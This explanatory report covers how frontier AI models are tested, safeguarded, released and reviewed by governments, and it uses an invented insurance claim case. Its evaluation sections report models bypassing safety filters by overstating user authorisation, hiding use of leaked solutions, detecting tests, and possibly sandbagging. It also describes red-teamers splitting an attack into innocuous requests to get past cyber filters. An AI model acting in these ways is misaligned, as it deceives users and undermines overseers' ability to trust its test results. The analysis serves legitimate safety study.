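# Testing Frontier AI Systems and Bringing Them into the Economy

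## The path of a frontier model from the laboratory into ordinary work

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models and sell access to them. Banks, hospitals, ministries, insurers and individuals use them for work that the builders did not choose in advance. A model gets from the laboratory into that work through people who test, approve, buy, connect and monitor it. These people work for the developer, governments, software vendors, customers or courts, and nobody manages the whole process.

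*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses "frontier" to describe the most capable foundation models. Foundation models take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then power many different applications. The set of frontier models changes quickly. The report's examples from March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, neither of which would qualify now. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

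These models can do far more than those of a year ago. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that AI could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and listed mathematics that needs new insight among the things AI could not do. AI now often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI, but it still performs better on tests than on paid work.

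### Models, systems and agents

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Almost everyone uses models through AI systems. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools, permissions and instructions around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The European Commission likewise says in its guidance on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

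An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission holds that the Act's rules for models and systems cover them.

The distinction between model and system matters because changing only the system can change performance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave models a series of multi-step cyberattack exercises and raised the amount of text they could process on each from 10 million tokens (word fragments) to 100 million. Performance rose by 59% without retraining. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, described the result in August 2026 to American insurance regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and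 Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) record his conclusion that approving a model may not be the same as approving a deployment. More time, better tools or wider permissions can change the risk even when the model stays the same.

### Who does what

The developer is the company that trains a model and offers it to others. EU law calls this company a "provider", and the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a company that builds someone else's model into its own system as a "downstream provider". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

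Evaluators run structured tests, called evaluations, to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring that restrict what users can get from the model. Some evaluators work for the developer, some for government institutes, and some for independent organisations.

Two kinds of regulators deal with AI, and they rarely meet. A few, such as the European Commission's AI Office, oversee the developers of general-purpose models. Many more oversee an industry, such as banking or insurance, and encounter AI because the firms they supervise have started using it.

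### A storm claim

The following case is invented, but it stays close to what insurers do. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers surveyed in 25 countries already used generative AI, most of them at the proof-of-concept stage. They rely heavily on outside suppliers, either buying finished products or building on models that others have trained (EIOPA, 2026). Imsirovic named claims summaries for adjusters, the employees who settle claims, as one use he sees.

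A developer trains a new model in the spring. Its staff gather and clean an enormous body of text, then spend weeks or months training the model on it, using tens of thousands of specialised chips, so that the model learns patterns in the text ("pre-training"). They then refine the model by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't ("post-training"). During post-training, they reward summaries for being short. As a result, when a later document in a thick file corrects a figure in an earlier one, the model occasionally reports the earlier figure and leaves out the correction. Say this happens in one thick file out of 200.

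At this point only the developer could catch the problem, because outsiders can see almost none of the training data, reward rules or internal test results. The developer's staff can see all of these, but none of them is thinking about roof repairs.

The developer's own team and a government institute then test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether its safeguards withstand attack. The developer decides how much access the institute gets. Neither team tests the model on long, contradictory files, though either could have, and they could learn little about this from a good score on the standard tests. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about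 as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions.

The developer releases the model in the summer, with a document describing its abilities and limits. A regulator of AI developers can read that document and, if the law allows, ask for more. The regulator can't see any claims files, because no insurer has connected the model to them yet. A software vendor then builds a claims tool on the model. The vendor writes the standing instructions, decides how to feed in long files, and tries the tool on sample documents. It can inspect all of its own work, but it can examine the model only through the answers it gives.

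An insurer buys the tool. Before switching it on, a careful employee runs it on 100 old claims with thick files and checks each summary by hand. The test is sensible but will probably miss the flaw, because with an error rate of one in 200, the chance of finding no errors in 100 files is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%. The tool passes, and in September the insurer connects it to live claims files. Each adjuster now gets a half-page summary instead of an 80-page file.

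In November the developer releases an improved version of the model, and the vendor passes it on. The insurer has changed nothing, but the error rate on thick files is now one in 20. If the same employee had rerun the same 100 files, the chance of seeing at least one mistake would have been more than 99%. Nobody reran them, because nobody told the insurer that the model had changed. Imsirovic warned the regulators that a vendor's change can alter how a system behaves even when the insurer changes nothing, and that the contract terms that would help, testing rights and notice of important updates, can be hard to get.

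The adjuster is the next person who could catch the error, and in principle the best placed, because the full file is one click away. Imsirovic told the NAIC group that when he asks insurers how they control these tools, the answer he hears most consistently is that a human is in the loop. He said that for this answer to be worth something, the reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question the result. An adjuster with forty claims to settle by five o'clock has the information and authority but not enough time.

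In February, a homeowner receives a letter from her insurer. Her contractor first estimated the storm damage at $6,000, then lifted the shingles, found the boards beneath soaked, and sent a second estimate of $14,000. The insurer has paid on the first. She can see only the letter and her own paperwork, and neither mentions AI. She complains to the state insurance department, which can demand the claim file, the AI tool's summary of it, and the insurer's records of how it tested the tool. (Twelve states spent much of 2026 trying out a common set of questions for such inquiries.) An examiner who compares the summary with the file finds the error within minutes.

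The department got this far only because of a complaint, and it is looking at only one insurer. The same tool may be running at thirty others, each of which sees only its own claims. The developer serves all of them and may have logs of the summaries, depending on its contracts, but it doesn't know what any roof cost.

### Rules that start from a use

Carelessness was partly to blame, and better habits at the vendor or the insurer would have helped. But the problem is also structural, because the developer does not know how the model is used and the deployer does not know the model itself.

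Most product safety rules assume that somebody knows what the product is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines where frontier models cause problems for the standard stages of risk management. The problems start at the first stage, defining the product's intended use. That definition is the basis for identifying the likely users, operating conditions and foreseeable misuses, and then for deciding how much risk is acceptable. American aviation rules can require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, because everyone agrees on what a flight-hour is. There is no such unit for a model that summarises storm claims in one office and drafts sermons in another. Developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger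 protections. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only a proxy for risk and often leaves out the setting in which harm would happen.

The EU's legal vocabulary also assumes that a system has a particular purpose. The European Commission text defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, and its "performance" as the ability to achieve that purpose. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Read literally, these definitions mean that a system with no particular purpose has no performance to measure. The EU's drafters dealt with this by creating separate duties for general-purpose models. Those duties establish on paper who must do what, but they don't give the developer knowledge of the particular work the model will be used for.

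One could object that none of this is new. Steel and spreadsheets also have many uses, and the law manages by holding their users responsible for the result. American insurance regulators take roughly this view. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* page tells insurers that any decision they make with the help of AI must comply with existing insurance laws. Imsirovic likewise thought that AI creates no separate category of risk for insurers, only new and faster ways for existing risks to arise.

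This objection is good, and in the invented case it is the reason the homeowner gets her other $8,000. But it assigns responsibility to a party that has little ability to inspect what it is responsible for. An engineer can test a steel beam and rely on it not to change. The insurer's tool changed in November without the insurer deciding to change it, and even the developer's researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Ziosi and colleagues also find no standard way to list how the parts of a composite system depend on each other, or who is responsible for the connections between them. This creates blind spots where one company's product connects to another's, which is where the storm claim went wrong.

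Agents make this harder because they remove the adjuster. If the insurer's tool also paid claims, the wrong summary would lead to a wrong payment with nobody checking it first, and the insurer would have to rely on action logs, spending limits and some way of reversing what the agent had done. According to Imsirovic, insurers are still mostly piloting agents. Elsewhere, payment infrastructure for agents is growing fast. He cited a count by the UK institute showing that the number of servers that let AI agents make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes responsibility for the risks of agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. A court deciding who pays for an agent's mistake would face the same division of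 responsibility, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate.

### Transformative AI

The systems discussed so far make mistakes that a homeowner can spot by reading her post. Some researchers and funders are more concerned with what they call transformative AI, which roughly means AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This use of the term goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which explains the priorities of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

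Karnofsky saw that this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed version with three conditions, any one of which would be enough. The first is that AI can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. The second is that AI can perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is that a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition. He put the chance of AI meeting at least one of these conditions by 2036 at 10% or more.

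Transformative AI is defined by its effects. The more familiar term, "artificial general intelligence", is about abilities, and usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. AI that enormously sped up a few sciences but was poor at everything else might be transformative without being general. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal make the same contrast in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. They credit Karnofsky with the definition but add that the change would take much less time than the earlier revolutions did, a condition not in his wording. The definition refers to change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which changed how most people on Earth live, but the term is easily taken to mean something milder. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, and suspected that talk of a "4th industrial revolution"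 was partly to blame.

Testing frontier models and bringing them into the economy, as companies and governments do it now, may also prepare a society for AI of that kind. An insurer that logs what its tools do, retests after every update and can switch back to an older version would want the same safeguards with much stronger systems, and a government institute that has learned to test models before release would still need that skill. The storm claim is a reason for doubt. The error was small and did its damage slowly, and it came to light because a person outside the chain had the papers to prove it. If AI systems were also doing the work of the adjuster, the vendor and the examiner, it isn't obvious who would have a second estimate to compare with theirs. People who work on AI policy disagree about how far effort on today's problems helps with later ones, and much of the disagreement is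 about which of these checks would still work.

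## How developers test a model and decide how widely to release it

The company that trained the model runs the first of these checks, then decides who may use the model. The details of the tests matter because the company designs them, judges the results and earns the revenue if the model passes.

Developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a model has one. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. They report the test results in a system card, which they release with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers nearly every step of this process.

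### Choosing the risks and fixing the thresholds

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all test whether their models can help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. They differ on manipulation. Google DeepMind added a threshold for it in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. Anthropic tests how well its models can run an influence campaign.

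These lists leave out everyday errors like the one in the storm claim. The companies could fairly answer that an insurer can pay the missing money later, while nobody can undo an epidemic. Even for misuse, the lists depend on what staff happened to think of. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically work through the possible misuses of their systems.

The developer sets capability thresholds for each risk. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known one with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace one of the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. For cyberattacks, the threshold separates models that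 help human attackers use known techniques from models that can run whole operations alone and invent new methods.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a "High" level for known biological threats and a "Critical" level for novel ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical needs them during development. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its own critical levels so that staff are warned in time to prepare.

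All of these thresholds are described in words, so someone has to judge whether a model's test scores meet them. At the lower thresholds, the companies have chosen caution when in doubt. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model has reached CB-1, but applies the protections anyway. OpenAI did the same for biology with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm.

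At the higher CB-2 threshold, by contrast, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short, because the model has few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and often makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence, pointed out that this conclusion depends mostly on how the model did in exercises with human testers.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the November successor also stays below CB-2, but wanted to know what score would have put it above. He called such assessments "a function of vibes". He thinks most of the decisions are good, but he objected to the one on AI research. In September, Anthropic placed its model below the AI research threshold partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. In November, Mowshowitz reports, the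 nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as three. Anthropic still placed the new model below the threshold. When an estimate is that uncertain and that close to the threshold, the decision depends on judgment, and here the company itself makes that judgment.

Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. OpenAI reserved the right in 2025 to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Some revision is unavoidable because nobody can foresee which abilities models will develop first. But if a developer can change a threshold as its model approaches it, the threshold is a weaker commitment than the word suggests.

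### Drawing out what the model can do

If a model refuses to answer a dangerous question, testers still don't know whether it could have answered. They therefore use a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and switch off the filters around it. They also give it tools, time to reason, and many attempts. This process is called elicitation, and small changes in it can change the result. For example, ExploitBench tests how well models can attack known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.8 of the 16 markers of progress towards a full takeover. The average rose to 12.6 when the testing software prompted it to continue each time it stopped early.

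Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators can often only send questions and read answers, and that they get days for work that needs weeks. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who have only the public version may measure its filters instead of the model's capabilities. In-house testers have better access but can still struggle to elicit a model's full capabilities. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier stage of training and occasionally refused or underperformed on sensitive biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not affect its conclusions.

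Other tests have become too easy. In one, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5, so the next model can score only slightly higher, however capable it is. Researchers call such a test saturated. Anthropic has dropped another cyber test for this reason and called its result on influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the test seemed saturated. On a set of virology questions with images, human experts averaged 0.22 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. When a model already scores that far above experts, a slightly higher score is little evidence of whether anyone could use it to do the laboratory work.

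Developers therefore rely heavily on human judgment. Anthropic asked experts to rate, on a scale from 0 to 4, the model's help with planning an attack, where 4 meant insight that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters and such varied ratings, replacing one expert could change the overall result.

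Anthropic also ran a defensive planning exercise. Five biologists with doctorates, working with specialists in using AI, had 16 hours to devise a strategy against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams with a plant disease expert scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from which teams, and the best team without such an expert beat one of the two on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

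That suggests the model narrows the gap between generalists and specialists. But the testers also saw it reassure users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Only users who knew enough to do so caught its errors, while the others kept working from them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 novices did real laboratory work between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use mid-2025 language models and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants carried out tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

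Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI lowering the success rate or more than doubling it.

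The trial is good evidence that a 2025 chatbot did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but much weaker evidence that it didn't help them at all. So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size would probably not have detected an effect even if AI had doubled the completion rate. Novices are also only part of the concern, because a trained biologist who needs help with one step might gain more. The models used in the trial are now well over a year old.

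This last limit is hard to get around. The laboratory work took a summer, and the results appeared the following February. By comparison, Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. Developers can't run a trial like this on every model before release, so they have to estimate how people would do from faster tests. The trial gives reason to think those estimates could be too high or too low.

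### How the model tends to behave

A model may rarely or never do something it is capable of. To find out what Mythos 5.1 tends to do, Anthropic had two other models put it through about 2,100 scenarios each, playing roles such as users with bad intentions and users in distress. Anthropic then scored the transcripts. Staff also monitored the model during their own work. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they monitored, it got around a safety filter or a broken permission check to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

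Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on coding problems whose solutions were available in the files, for instance in a newer release of the same software. The model used the leaked solution without telling the user 70% of the time. No threshold for catastrophic risk covers this behavior, but it might matter to a bank that wants to know where its code came from.

All such results depend on the model behaving in tests as it would in real use, and models can often tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. On their measure, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and humans scored 0.92.

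Anthropic now also looks inside the model for signs that it has detected a test, using a second program that turns the model's internal activity at a given word into a description in English. In one simulated conversation, a user who had grown heavily dependent on the model talked with it for many months. The model handled this well. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but the descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". In other transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the situation as a fake one designed to see if it would refuse, and it complied anyway. A model that detects a test may therefore score better or worse than it would in real use.

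Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged these transcripts, most of which came from an early version of the model, so they don't show how often this happens. The English descriptions may also be wrong. In its risk assessment, Anthropic lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

In the worst case, a model would deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had a grader model score 500 transcripts from biology tests and 300 from cyber tests for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10.

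### What a clean test proves

How reassuring are 500 clean transcripts? Suppose that each run of a test fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

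The insurer's employee in the storm case checked 100 files. Finding no errors in them would rule out error rates above about 3%, but the tool's actual rate was 0.5%. Anthropic's 500 biology transcripts showed no sandbagging, but it could still occur in up to 0.6% of cases, even if the grader catches every instance. Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 clean runs, and ruling out one that occurs once in a million takes about three million. Even a one-in-a-million failure rate would mean 100 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million conversations a day.

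Developers can pay to test a model on three million short questions, but they can't feasibly run three million six-hour agent tasks or tests with three million novices.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble real use. The 250 Firefox attempts covered 50 types of crash, five times each, so they provide less information than 250 unrelated problems would. Real users paste in corrupted files, switch languages halfway through, connect tools that the testers never had, and keep one conversation going for months. A failure rate measured on tidy test cases can be a poor estimate of the rate in real use, even if it is accurate for those cases.

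The problem is worse with attackers, because they choose their inputs. If one phrasing in ten million gets past a filter, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can keep using it and post it online. It therefore makes more sense to measure how much work it takes a determined person to get past the filter, instead of the average failure rate.

### Attacking the safeguards

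Fable 5.1's protection against hacking has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes on anything that looks related to cyberattacks. A separate language model then takes the probe's result into account and decides whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's products, a weaker model answers the blocked request instead.

Anthropic tests this with an automated attacker that gets 400 calls per task, gets feedback when the filters block it, and can go back and try another route. Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, whose testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working attacks out of Fable 5.1. They found no technique that worked across tasks and never got a complete attack from Fable alone.

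They did find a way to get useful pieces. In ten sessions they split the attack into requests that looked educational or defensive, such as a fix and a test for the fix, and never showed Fable the target or the overall aim. Four of the ten sessions produced a working attack, each time after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic replies that this took a lot of manual work and that weaker models could probably do as well unaided. That may be right for these tasks, several of which used well-known flaws. The method is still a problem for any filter, because Anthropic's policy allows each request.

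### Publishing the system card

The system card brings all of this together on the day of release. It is informative, but readers can check very little of it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared Anthropic's card with cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's had more on how models compare and on contamination, where test questions end up in the training data and inflate the scores. But some of its headline results came from internal tests, large computing budgets or settings that outsiders cannot get. Simula notes that this is common across the industry.

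A system card also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and by 11 June the company had revised its description of one of the safeguards. Filters are separate software, so a developer can change them without retraining the model, which is very useful when someone has just found a gap in them. But published results may then describe a combination of model and filters that is no longer in use.

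Even on release day, a combined system can behave differently from its parts. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with all components switched on, the system behaved slightly worse on several measures because it passed some conversations to older models that behave less well.

### Deciding who gets the model

The developer can release the model to everyone, restrict it to users it has vetted, publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or wait.

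General release spreads the benefits most widely and produces evidence that no laboratory can, since millions of people will try things the testers never imagined. The safeguards then have to hold against all of those people. Restricted access relies less on safeguards, because the developer knows who its users are and can watch them more closely. In cybersecurity, it can also give defenders a head start, so that they find and repair flaws before attackers get a model that finds them too. The drawback is that a private company chooses which defenders get access. A national bank will probably be included, but a two-person team that maintains free software the bank depends on may never hear that access is being offered.

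Publishing the weights lets anyone download the model, run it on their own machines, study it and adapt it. This would have helped the insurer in the storm case, because nobody could have changed its model in November without its knowledge. But users can also train the refusals out of such a model, and the developer cannot roll back or shut down the copies they have downloaded. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends keeping both options wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The developer can still test, before release, how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one further in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and concluded that it still fell short of "High".

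Delaying a model's release gives testers time to run slow experiments and everyone else time to prepare. It also withholds the model's benefits, and a competitor may release something similar with worse safeguards in the meantime. The developer can still use the model during the delay. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their own work before anyone outside the company could buy it. Delaying public release therefore doesn't address concerns about what a model might do inside an AI company.

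### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic has combined these choices. In early April 2026 it began what *Behold Mythos!* calls strictly limited distribution of Claude Mythos Preview. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations received it. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

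The company had deliberately made Fable's filters overcautious so that it could release the model quickly, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That average doesn't show how unevenly the filters affect users, since a biologist might trigger them all day even if most people would never notice them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that set them off "sometimes comically" broad.

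Someone soon found a way past Fable 5's first safeguards. This led the US government to impose export controls, and the model became unavailable. When it returned around the beginning of July, it had a new filter that blocked the bypass in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

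The current pair dates from 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are again one model. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, in most of the company's own applications Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions. By default, customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which some hospitals and law firms will dislike.

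The arrangement has several advantages. Most people's work has nothing to do with weapons or hacking, so they can use nearly all of the model's capabilities. Someone whose harmless question triggers a filter still gets an answer from a model that was close to the best available in the spring. If Anthropic had waited for perfect filters, the public would probably have kept using the older models for everything.

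Filters make a model somewhat less useful even to people who have no interest in the blocked subjects. The blogger paddo (2026) noticed in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic's own results put Fable 5.1 behind Mythos 5.1 by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber filters had tripped on tasks unrelated to hacking. For the 5.2 pair, Anthropic reports a gap of only 0.7 points on a related test of scientific work, 74.6% against 75.3%. The tests differ, so the smaller gap doesn't establish that the filters have improved.

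Defenders lose the most from limits on what a model will do. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code and attackers often don't. This distinction is sensible, but it hurts a hospital whose scanners and infusion pumps run on software that it bought without the source code. The hospital's security team can apply for access to Mythos and wait for an answer, while criminals who have another tool don't need to apply.

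Only the filters separate the two products, so anyone who gets past them can use Mythos without applying or being vetted. That weakness in the design is a reason to make the filters strict, but the hospital's case is a reason to loosen them. Nobody can count the attacks the filters prevented or the security holes they kept defenders from closing, so Anthropic has to use its judgement to decide how strict they should be. It changed the settings three times in the first three months.

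## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

Governments also test some frontier models in the weeks before release. In the United States and Britain, developers agree to this testing, and neither country's testing institute can order them to hand over a model. Both institutes date from 2023. Since then, the American one has changed its name twice, and the British one has become much larger and better funded, although the leading developers are American.

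### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary procedure for developers of models that are unusually good at hacking.

The procedure starts with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can attack computer systems. Three bodies develop it: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They also have to decide how capable a model must be for the rest of the procedure to apply.

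A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is training is over that threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. A model over the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

Next, under the order, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Press accounts often misdescribe this period as the 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give the model to a group of banks on 1 March, the government's access could start on 30 January, and the public might not get the model until well after 1 March. Thirty days is much longer than the UK institute got with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but far too short for anything like the laboratory trial with novices.

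The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together, to give defenders a head start. The order also asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. That could help a hospital that runs infusion pumps on software it can't inspect. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who would pay.

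Under a final clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Formally, a developer can decline at every step.

In practice the government has other ways to restrict models, such as the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June. Later that month it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No American administration had previously asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released the model on 9 July after working closely with officials, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

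The order gives nobody the power to block a release, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product for weeks has a strong reason to volunteer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime", which seems about right as a description of the incentives, though it overstates the powers the order grants.

### What is known of the August framework

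The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline but declined to say what they had written. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the lack of a secrecy requirement was no reason to "broadcast" the framework "to everyone".

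Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies went through the framework at the White House the next day, and most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model while it stays in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This lets the government test roughly what customers will get, but leaves the developer little time to fix serious problems.

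The framework also limits employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees, though the leaked wording is too vague to be sure. If that reading is right, this is one of the more significant provisions, because companies normally use their new models heavily before selling them.

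Leaving out open models seems to conflict with the framework's purpose. Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Nolan also notes that the models Washington worries about most are open ones from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies would be very unlikely to send their models to the NSA anyway. American companies that publish weights might, but they don't know whether they can. Some of them fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

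The administration has not published the list of trusted partners or said whether a foreign government could be one. The White House did not immediately answer when Rozen asked how officials would score the tests and report the results (*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished as of 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). Groups from the left and the right had by then jointly asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

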